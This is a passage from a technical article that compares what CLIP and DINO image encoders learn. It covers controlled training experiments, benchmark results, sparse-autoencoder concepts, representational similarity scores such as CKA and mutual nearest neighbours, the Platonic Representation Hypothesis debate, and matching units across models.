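Comparing the released models can't test these predictions, because CLIP processed 12.8 billion training examples (400 million image-caption pairs, 32 times each) and the original DINO only 384 million (1.28 million images, 300 times each). *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training a CLIP and a DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. Both models used the same mid-sized Vision Transformer, optimiser and learning rate, and made 20 passes through the data, but only CLIP received the captions.

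The first test of the encoders used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen encoder's activations. Probe accuracy is a good measure here because it barely depends on the coordinates of the activations. If an invertible linear map changes those coordinates, the probe's weights can cancel it, just as the first layer of DINO's head can. A large gap in accuracy between two encoders must therefore reflect a difference in what a linear classifier can extract from them.

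| Linear probe accuracy (%) | Released CLIP | Released DINO | Controlled CLIP | Controlled DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Models of car | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Species of bird | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Kinds of flower | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The two controlled encoders are about equally good at ImageNet's classes, but CLIP is 20.6 points better at telling car models apart. The gap between the released models is almost as large (19.6 points), so captions probably cause most of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine-grained recognition in general, but flowers are an exception. The released CLIP is 6.5 points better on flowers, but with equal data DINO is 2 points better. A likely reason is that people who post a picture of a car tend to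 name the model, while many who post a flower just write "flower".

The group then searched the training images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. In the examples they show, pairs that only CLIP places close together contain the same type of object or the same words, often in different visual styles. Pairs that only DINO places close together share colours or a style, and sometimes show similar things in different orientations.

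Liu and colleagues added two numerical tests because a few chosen examples can't establish a general pattern. For images that each contained a different letter or digit, the average cosine similarity between images was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. They interpret the lower values as suggesting that CLIP is more sensitive to letters and digits, and DINO to simple patterns.

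The result for letters fits the prediction about text. The difference of 0.019 for patterns is too small to support a strong conclusion, especially with so few test images. Cosine similarities also change when activations are stretched unevenly, and DINO's loss only partly determines this stretching. The similarity of 0.877 between letters shows that they make up a small part of DINO's vectors, but a trained classifier might still identify the letters from those vectors.

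### Which questions benefit from captions

A multimodal language model answers questions about images by passing an image encoder's activations through a small adapter network into a language model. Liu and colleagues built two versions of one such model, LLaVA-1.5, using their CLIP and their DINO as the encoders. They tested both versions on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, first with the language model Vicuna-7B and then with the newer Qwen2-7B.

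| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.23 | 46.20 | 57.90 | 54.02 |
| Reasoning | 41.17 | 41.50 | 47.74 | 47.56 |
| Documents and charts | 33.15 | 33.07 | 40.62 | 39.86 |
| Reading text in images | 47.50 | 40.00 | 51.40 | 47.59 |
| Average | 41.44 | 40.71 | 49.69 | 47.72 |

With Vicuna, the encoders differ clearly only in reading text, where CLIP leads by 7.5 points. The text-reading category combines two of the 20 datasets, one about book covers and similar images and one about text in everyday scenes. DINO's largest lead is 0.3 points, on reasoning, and it disappears with Qwen2, so these results give little support to the claim that DINO is better at purely visual questions.

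The result also depends on the language model. With Qwen2 and the same encoders, CLIP's lead in reading text is half as large, and CLIP gains a lead of 3.9 points on general questions. A difference in answers can therefore reflect what the language model can use, as well as what the encoder contains. Liu and colleagues reported scores on the same questions they had used to choose the best stage of training, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high.

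Two other ways of learning from captions gave slightly lower averages with Vicuna. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a frozen Vicuna as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5%. Having captions at all seems to matter more than the exact loss, at least at this scale.

The experiment shows that captions alone can change what an encoder learns from a given set of images. It is weaker evidence about the released models, which were trained on far more images than the controlled ones. A concept might be missing from the released DINOv2 because its training had no captions, or because its selected images rarely showed that concept. DINOv2 was also trained with the masked-patch objective, which the original DINO lacks.

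### Learning to read without captions

A larger experiment suggests that much of the gap in reading text closes with scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINOv2 models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images, again giving the captions only to CLIP. They then connected each frozen encoder to the same language model and tested it on questions from 16 datasets.

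CLIP's scores stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while DINO's kept rising. DINO had the higher average from 5 billion parameters onward. It also led by a growing margin on questions that depend mainly on looking carefully at the image, and it nearly caught up on text and charts. When Fan and colleagues increased the number of images that the largest DINO processed in training from 1 billion to 8 billion, only its scores on text and charts kept improving throughout, and they closed the remaining gap with CLIP.

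The content of the training images also mattered. DINO models trained only on ImageNet did not improve with size, and a higher proportion of images containing text especially helped with reading. Captions therefore seem to make reading easier to learn, but a model can also learn it from images alone if it processes enough of them. The 7.5-point gap that Liu and colleagues measured probably depends on their smaller dataset and model.

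Like DINO, masked autoencoders learn from images alone, but they do so by filling in hidden parts of an image. Fan and colleagues trained them on the same collection. The autoencoders read text better than DINO at every size tested but did worse in the other categories. So what a model retains depends on more than whether it was trained with captions.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

The best-known evidence that CLIP misses visual details comes from Tong and colleagues (2024). In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, they searched two image collections for pairs with cosine similarity above 0.95 in OpenAI's CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these "CLIP-blind" pairs, looked for the visible differences in each, and wrote questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. They then used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and text.

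They used these to make MMVP-VLM, a test for CLIP-type models with 15 image pairs for each pattern. A model passes a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions, so guessing independently for each image would pass 25% of pairs.

| Encoder | All patterns (%) | Orientation (%) | Colour and appearance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 19.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| MetaCLIP, huge | 25.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
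| EVA-02 CLIP, 5 billion parameters | 33.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| SigLIP, 0.9 billion parameters | 37.8 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| DFN CLIP, huge | 39.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 |

The later encoders do better, but size doesn't explain their ranking. MetaCLIP and DFN have the same number of parameters and differ by 14 points, while SigLIP beats a model more than five times larger. Orientation is still difficult for every encoder, as we'd expect if captions rarely mention it. Scores for individual patterns are imprecise because each pair counts for 6.7 points.

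Part of the improvement may come from how Tong and colleagues selected the pairs. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes the collection as adversarial to the original CLIP. An encoder with different blind spots would probably do better on these pairs even if it made just as many mistakes overall. The search also covered only pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't, so it shows that CLIP has gaps, but not that DINOv2 has fewer.

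A cosine of 0.95 also doesn't mean that CLIP has lost the difference. Two vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$ apart, so their distance is 0.32 at a cosine of 0.95 and 0.89 at a cosine of 0.6. A linear map that stretched space by a factor of 2.8 along the direction in which the two vectors differ would turn the first distance into the second. This doesn't show that one linear map could do so for all such pairs at once, but the pairs don't rule it out.

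Tong and colleagues mixed CLIP's and DINOv2's activations in LLaVA to see whether DINOv2's supply what CLIP's lack. With CLIP alone, LLaVA answered both questions correctly for 5.5% of the image pairs. A mixture with 75% DINOv2 raised this to 18.7%, but DINOv2 alone reached only 13.4%, even though the researchers had chosen the pairs because DINOv2 separates them. LLaVA also followed instructions less well as the share of DINOv2 grew. DINOv2 may separate some pairs by a difference that the question isn't about, or its activations may be harder for the language model to use.

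Changes elsewhere in the system had a similar effect. At the higher image resolution, LLaVA scored 6.0%, while LLaVA-1.5, a later version trained on more instruction data, scored 24.7%. Both use CLIP encoders, so not all of LLaVA's errors come from what CLIP discarded. LLaVA-1.5 still did no better than random guessing, which would score 25%.

*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) later improved CLIP on these pairs by training it to match DINOv2's embeddings. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports a substantial gain from longer captions and data from instruction-based image editing, without training CLIP to imitate DINOv2. That gain fits the argument from the loss, since keeping a detail helps CLIP match images to captions that describe it.

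### Concepts inside DINOv2

None of these tests shows which features DINOv2 uses. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for them by training a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's activations for ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder has 32,000 latents, of which about eight are active for each token, and its dictionary vectors stay close to real activations. It explained more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

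They then measured how much each concept contributes to a task. A linear classifier multiplies an activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W^\top$. Replacing $a$ with its reconstruction $zD$ gives

$$aW^\top\approx zDW^\top=zW',\qquad W'=DW^\top .$$

Each entry of $W'$ is the effect of one concept on one output, and multiplying that effect by the concept's average activation gives the concept's importance for that output. A concept with an average activation of 0.1 and an effect of 5 scores 0.5, slightly more than the 0.4 for a concept with an average activation of 0.4 and an effect of 1. The method works for any task with a linear output layer.

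Different tasks depended on different concepts:

- Classification used the widest range. For several animals, one of the three most important concepts was active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts.
- For segmentation, which outlines the objects in an image, all of the 50 most important concepts responded to edges and contours.
- Depth estimation used concepts for perspective lines, for shadows, and for sudden changes in fine texture. The group found these three families by altering the images, for example by blurring out shadows, and checking which concepts changed.

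The Elsewhere concepts show that naming a concept by where it is active can be misleading. One that is active around a rabbit looks like a concept for grass, but it stopped being active when Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit. A patch token can contain information about the rest of the image, so a concept may describe something outside the patches where it is active.

Hundreds of other concepts are active only on register tokens, extra tokens that, like the summary token, belong to no single patch. These concepts respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that DINO is sensitive to style, and with the idea that training a model to match crops favours what all parts of an image share.

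Fel and colleagues found concepts for edges, depth cues and lighting in DINOv2, which are roughly what its training should favour. They did not run the same analysis on CLIP, which may have many of these concepts too. Checking this requires describing both models with the same dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues used this approach and found some concepts that only one model uses.

Fel and colleagues also question whether concepts are best described as directions. In their dictionary, many vectors cluster together, and three concepts that encode position are active in every image. They suggest that a token combines several choices, such as rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures, and that a concept is a region around typical examples. If this hypothesis is correct, comparing single directions in CLIP and DINO would miss part of what the models share.

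### Changes to the layout of a scene

DINO's training favours layout, so it might be expected to detect a moved object better than CLIP does. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the two directly in *Same Space or Not*. Each of their 1,000 questions has four views of a virtual room, one of them rendered after they moved, rotated, removed or otherwise changed something. They ran 17 encoders on the views and, for each encoder, picked the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three.

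The nine CLIP encoders found the changed view in 19.0% to 21.7% of cases, and the four DINOv2 encoders in 16.9% to 18.6%. Chance was 25%, and people scored 83.3%. The encoders score below chance because Cao and colleagues included unchanged views that look unusual, such as ones where the camera angle reveals new objects. CLIP's slightly higher score may only mean that changes of viewpoint affect its vectors less. The test shows that overall similarity is a poor way to detect a spatial change, but patch activations might still contain information about the change.

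Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used patch activations in *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*. They gave a language model tools for comparing patches within and between photographs, and the model wrote a report without access to the photographs. The same model then answered a spatial question using both the photographs and the report. On average over three benchmarks, reports based on DINOv3 led to better answers than reports based on CLIP for four of the five language models tested.

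The advantage was not consistent. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, DINOv3 scored 33.1% to CLIP's 26.7% on questions about robot workspaces, but CLIP scored 58.7% to DINOv3's 55.1% on a benchmark of indoor scenes. DINOv3 also had a finer grid of patches, 37 across compared with CLIP's 16, which could help it locate objects regardless of what it had learned. When Yang and colleagues replaced the features of all their encoders with random noise in a related test, 2.2 of the 5.1 points of improvement remained. DINO's advantage on spatial questions is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't show that it comes from training without captions.

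## Can a single score say how alike two encoders are?

Linear probes and questions about images compare two encoders on one property at a time. For an overall comparison, researchers usually compute a similarity score. They run both encoders on the same images, measure how similar each pair of images is within each encoder, and check how well the two sets of measurements agree. They don't have to match CLIP's features to DINO's first, because the similarity of two images within either encoder is a single number, even if the encoders' vectors have different axes or different numbers of entries.

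### Three scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and is the most direct of these methods. For each encoder, it computes the distance between the activations for every pair of images, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ distances for $n$ images. The score is the correlation between the two encoders' lists of distances. Some researchers correlate the distances themselves, and others correlate only their ranks.

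Kornblith and colleagues (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a score for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ hold one encoder's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each entry, and let $Y$ hold the other encoder's activations of the same images. After subtracting the mean from every column, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

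The numerator equals $\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}(YY^\top)_{ij}$. For every pair of images, this multiplies their dot product in one encoder by their dot product in the other, so it is large when the encoders agree on which images are alike. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses much less of the information. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in encoder A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same in encoder B, then

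$$\text{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=10$, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both encoders.

| Score | Changes to one encoder that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations |
| RSA with ranked distances | The same, and any change that keeps the order of all the distances |
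| mKNN with distances | The same, and any change that keeps each image's set of $k$ neighbours |

All three scores therefore ignore the rotation that CLIP's loss leaves undetermined, but they don't ignore every invertible linear map. Canonical correlation, which Nielsen and colleagues used, does. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes this difference between CKA and a score based on canonical correlation. Ignoring every invertible linear map makes a score unreliable when there are fewer images than entries in the activations. With 768 entries and only 500 images, some linear map will take almost any set of vectors exactly to any other, so even unrelated encoders will get a perfect score.

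### A rotated encoder scores 1

Suppose encoder A outputs a vector with two entries, the first for the kind of place and the second for which way a dog faces. Encoder B outputs the same vector rotated by 90 degrees.

| Image | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | $(2,0)$ | $(0,2)$ |
| Kitchen | $(-2,0)$ | $(0,-2)$ |
| Dog facing left | $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ |
| Dog facing right | $(0,-1)$ | $(1,0)$ |

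Every column already has mean zero, and the three matrices in the formula are

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros on the diagonal of $X^\top Y$ show that A's first entry has no correlation with B's first entry, and likewise for the second entries. But

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{8^2+(-2)^2}{\sqrt{8^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+8^2}}=\frac{68}{68}=1 .$$

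So a perfect score is compatible with no coordinate matching at all.

### A few directions can decide the score

In this example, the direction that separates the beach from the kitchen contributes 64 of the numerator's 68. The direction for dogs has a quarter as much variance but contributes only 4. To see how this affects the score, we can change encoder A and compare it with the original.

| Change to encoder A | CKA with the original |
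|---|---|
| Double the second entry | 0.86 |
| Set the second entry to zero | 0.97 |
| Set the first entry to zero | 0.24 |

Doubling the second entry loses no information, whereas setting it to zero gives the two dogs the same vector. Yet doubling the entry lowers CKA more than setting it to zero does. This is a concern for DINO because its training loss only partly determines how much variance each direction gets.

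The same imbalance holds in general. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of encoder A's $i$-th principal component (its directions of greatest variance, in order), and let $u_i$ be the values that this component takes over the images, scaled to length 1. With $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for encoder B, the formula becomes

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

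CKA gives a shared component with ten times the variance in both encoders a hundred times the weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes this effect in artificial data that researchers adjusted step by step to make it more similar to a reference dataset. CKA could become high while the data still failed to encode the task variables. If one component had much more variance than another, the smaller one added to the CKA score only late in the process.

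A single unusual image can have the same effect. Say that encoder A gives four photographs the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, while encoder B gives them 1, −1, 1 and −1. The encoders group the photographs in unrelated ways, and their CKA is 0. Now add a blank image, which both encoders place at 10 on a second axis where the four photographs have 0, and at 0 on the first axis. After centring, the second axis has a sum of squares of 80 and the first has 4, so

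$$\text{CKA}=\frac{80^2}{80^2+4^2}=0.998 .$$

Still, none of the four photographs has the same nearest neighbour in both encoders, so mKNN with $k=1$ correctly gives a score of 0.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential use of these scores. It proposes that as neural networks become larger and more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if they are trained on different data, for different objectives, or on images rather than text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the reality that produced them.

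For the vision experiment, Huh and colleagues collected 78 models, including DINO, CLIP, masked autoencoders and image classifiers. They computed mKNN with $k=10$ on 1,000 photographs of places. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 in this setup. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance, and grouped the models by how many tasks they solved. Models that solved most tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few.

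This is good evidence that strong vision models resemble each other more than weak ones do, at least in their neighbours, but weaker evidence about growth. The experiment sorted models by performance, and 61 of the 78 were ResNets, one untrained and most of the others trained on a range of realistic and synthetic image collections. The weaker models may differ because their training images differed. The averages also don't isolate the similarity between CLIP and DINO.

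A second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. CLIP was more similar to the language models than the other vision models were, but further training on ImageNet classes reduced that similarity. This fits the idea that captions shape what CLIP represents. But the highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

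Their theoretical argument, like Gupta and colleagues' argument about CLIP, starts from the ratio that determines the similarities in an ideal contrastive model, which is how often two things occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one caption, these ratios are the same for images and captions, so an image model and a language model should learn the same similarities. Real captions don't meet this condition, because a caption that fits a photograph of a dog usually fits its mirror image too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that more detailed captions raised the similarity between language and vision models.

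Their result also depends on the choice of score. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred mKNN because CKA also counts how similarly two models treat unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it narrows their claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists the dependence on this one measure among the puzzles still unexplained by the hypothesis. Duraphe, Smith and colleagues found in *The Platonic Universe* that similarity generally rises with model size for networks trained on different kinds of astronomical data, but they too used nearest neighbours.

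### How much similarity is chance?

Two encoders with nothing in common can still get a high CKA. For $n$ images and two sets of independent, normally distributed vectors with $d$ entries each, the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d} .$$

With 1,024 images, this gives 0.43 for 768 entries and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. For mKNN, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width.

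Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this effect produced much of the apparent convergence. Larger models are wider, which raises the CKA expected by chance. They are also deeper, so there are more pairs of layers to compare. Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs, which tends to rise with the number of pairs even when there is no real similarity.

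The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is to shuffle the images of one model, so that each image is paired with a random other one, and to recompute the whole score, including the search for the best layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated encoders would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

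A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close images showed no similarity after calibration. They concluded that models come to agree on which images are neighbours, but not on how far apart the images are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

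Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold comes from the layers that score highest on shuffled images, which may not be the layers that score highest on the real pairing. Suppose a middle layer scores 0.5 on the real pairing and 0.1 after shuffling, while the last layer scores 0.4 on both. Calibrating the middle layer alone gives $(0.5-0.1)/0.9=0.44$. Calibrating the maximum over both layers gives $(0.5-0.4)/0.6=0.17$.

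In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. The disappearance of the CKA trend therefore isn't good evidence against models converging in their overall geometry, though this result doesn't establish that they do.

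### How close is a neighbour?

In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement holds when closer neighbours are available, by comparing DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA as the number of images and captions increased to 15 million.

| Images and captions to choose from | mKNN, $k=10$ | mKNN, $k=1$ |
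|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a larger collection, the vision model tends to find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when $k$ grew with the collection so that it always covered 1% of the images. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. The ten neighbours that Gröger and colleagues call local also make up about 1% of the set, so by that standard they are already quite coarse.

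Shi and colleagues point out that if $k$ stays at 10 as the collection grows, the tenth neighbour gets much closer, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale. A low score on 15 million images therefore doesn't contradict a higher one on 1,024. That seems right, but the strong form of the hypothesis still fails, because two models with the same representation would agree at every scale, and these two don't.

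The result is less discouraging for comparisons within vision, because Koepke and colleagues found that scores for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. CLIP and DINO both receive the image itself, so a car's pose is available to both, even if CLIP's training does less to encourage representing it.

Researchers also dispute whether the agreement is only local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) note that CKA, unlike mKNN, covers all pairs of images and depends on the actual similarities rather than on which images are neighbours. To separate these two differences, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the images, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with the models'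 ability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened, for both trees and nearest neighbours.

You et al. conclude that models converge on the overall structure of relations as well as the local structure, though much less on distances. But a minimum spanning tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour, and Shi et al. found that these links make up about 88% of those that two models' trees share. The overlap between trees therefore measures mostly the same thing as mKNN with $k=1$. The trees share more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi et al. found no established trend with size among them.

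### Does a score carry over to other images?

A similarity score depends on the images used as well as the two encoders. Two encoders might agree closely on photographs of raccoons and hardly at all on photographs of sunflowers. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent the scores are from one dataset to another. They computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to textures and medical scans. For every two datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores.

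The correlation measures whether the same pairs of models are relatively similar on both datasets, regardless of the scores' size. If three pairs have CKA values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is 1. It averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So the ranking of model pairs mostly holds across datasets, but a particular CKA value doesn't. Aircraft and medical images agreed least with the other datasets. Chance similarity could explain part of the consistency, since a pair of wide encoders would score somewhat higher on every dataset.

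The training objective made the largest difference. Scores between self-supervised models, such as DINO, were the most consistent across datasets. Models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, were the most similar to one another, but their scores against supervised classifiers were the least consistent. Architecture had little effect, and model size had somewhat more. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained with captions or class labels learn particular categories, which are less useful for images outside those categories.

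The effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the training data, because only the image-text models had the largest datasets. The group also took activations from different places: usually an average over the image for self-supervised models, the image encoder's output for image-text models, and the layer before the classifier for supervised ones. Either the data or the choice of activations could explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues used the same images for CLIP and DINO, which would be a better test, but they did not measure this kind of consistency.

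Ciernik and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy usually have similar representations on datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, which counts against the idea that good models must become alike. When images contain many clues, such as an object and its usual background, there may be several good ways to classify them.

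### What a score of 0.5 leaves open

Very different situations can produce the same score, even on a fixed set of images and with chance similarity removed. The formula with principal components gives a CKA of 0.5 in each of these cases, if every component not listed as shared is unrelated between the encoders.

| What the two encoders have in common | CKA |
|---|---|
| One component with variance 10, but none of 100 others with variance 1 | $10^2/(10^2+100)=0.5$ |
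| 50 of 100 components with equal variance | $50/100=0.5$ |
| All 100 components with equal variance, each with a correlation of 0.71 | $100\times0.71^2/100\approx0.5$ |

Someone transferring an explanation from DINO to CLIP could use one component in the first case and fifty in the second. In the third, they could use every component, but each would transfer only roughly. An mKNN of 0.16 is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the two encoders have one or two of ten neighbours in common for most images, or that they have all ten in common for 16% of images and none for the rest.

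A high score also doesn't identify what the encoders agree about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the Platonic hypothesis on the grounds that similar organisation doesn't by itself settle what a system represents. CLIP and DINO might both place photographs of beaches close together, CLIP because their captions mention holidays and DINO because a strip of sand runs along the bottom. Ordinary beach photographs would have the same neighbours in both models, and only an unusual image, such as a desert or a crowded hotel pool, would reveal that their concepts differ.

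## How can matching and missing concepts be found once both models are trained?

Researchers can find concepts that CLIP and DINO share by looking for pairs of features, one from each model, that respond to the same images. This is called post-hoc matching because it starts from trained models and changes neither. Like the similarity scores, it works even though the two models have different coordinates.

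### Pairing units one to one

The simplest version uses single units, the individual entries of an activation. Run both models on the same $n$ images, and let $a_i$ be the value of a DINO unit on image $i$ and $b_i$ the value of a CLIP unit. Their correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}} .$$

The correlation between two units is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying one unit's values by ten doesn't change the correlation, so the two models' values can be on different scales.

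Suppose that three DINO units and three CLIP units have the correlations below. The names describe what each unit mostly responds to.

| | CLIP: dog's head | CLIP: person's face | CLIP: car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO: face | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| DINO: fur | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DINO: shadow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If we match each DINO unit with its best CLIP partner, the face and fur units both get CLIP's dog's-head unit. A one-to-one pairing uses each CLIP unit only once. Of the six such pairings here, the one with the highest total matches face with person's face, fur with dog's head, and shadow with car ($0.7+0.8+0.3=1.8$). Keeping the strongest single pair, face with dog's head, would give at most $0.9+0.1+0.3=1.3$. Trying every pairing would be impossible for models with hundreds of units, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so.

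The face unit isn't paired with its best partner because the algorithm maximises the total correlation across all pairs. The shadow unit is paired at a correlation of 0.3 only because every unit must have a partner. A pairing therefore doesn't establish that two units match, and someone still has to check each pair's correlation.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried both kinds of pairing on four image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. Some units had almost perfect counterparts in another network, but many had none with a correlation above 0.5. In one network, the share of units without such a counterpart was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Matching by mutual information instead of correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships,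 gave much the same pairs.

One possible reason is that networks divide up the same subject differently. If one network uses six units for human faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, predictions used an average of 2.5 units and had an error of 0.392, only slightly higher than the 0.372 without the penalty. Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the group did not fully understand.

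Given these results, unit matching is a poor way to show that a model lacks a concept. Three quarters of the units in a late layer can lack a close counterpart even when two networks differ only in their starting weights, so a DINO unit with no counterpart in CLIP is very weak evidence that CLIP lacks the concept.

### Units that many models share

Unit matching can still show that some concepts recur across models. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for matching units in eight vision models. Five were encoders: a supervised classifier, two versions of DINO, a masked autoencoder, and a CLIP model built on a convolutional network. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create images from random numbers.

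Dravid and colleagues matched units across encoders by comparing them with the units of a GAN. They generated 1,600 images with the GAN and ran each encoder on them. For each image, every unit produces a map of how active it is at each position. After resizing the maps to a common size, they correlated every encoder unit with every GAN unit over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five most correlated units. A DINO unit and a CLIP unit count as matching if both are paired with the same GAN unit.

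Matching typically gave around 50 shared concepts for a given set of images, after Dravid and colleagues merged GAN units that responded alike. Some concepts were parts of things, such as a person's head or hand, and others were contours, shading or skin tone. They also used the matches to edit images. They lowered the target value of a chosen GAN unit and searched for a new GAN input that produced that value, which in one case removed the beer from a glass. This is good evidence that the GAN unit has the meaning they gave it, but weaker evidence about the encoder units.

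Fifty is probably a poor estimate of how much CLIP and DINO have in common. A concept can pass the filter only if the GAN has a unit for it. The rule also requires no minimum correlation, and it links CLIP and DINO units only through the GAN. If two units each have correlation $r$ with the same GAN unit, the correlation between them can be as low as $2r^2-1$, which is 0.62 for $r=0.9$ but −0.02 for $r=0.7$.

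Correlation can also pick up what usually appears together. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched units for "tongue" in DINO and the GAN were active where the tongue would normally be. Both models may have learned where a tongue usually is, so the units could be a real match even if "tongue" is the wrong name for them.

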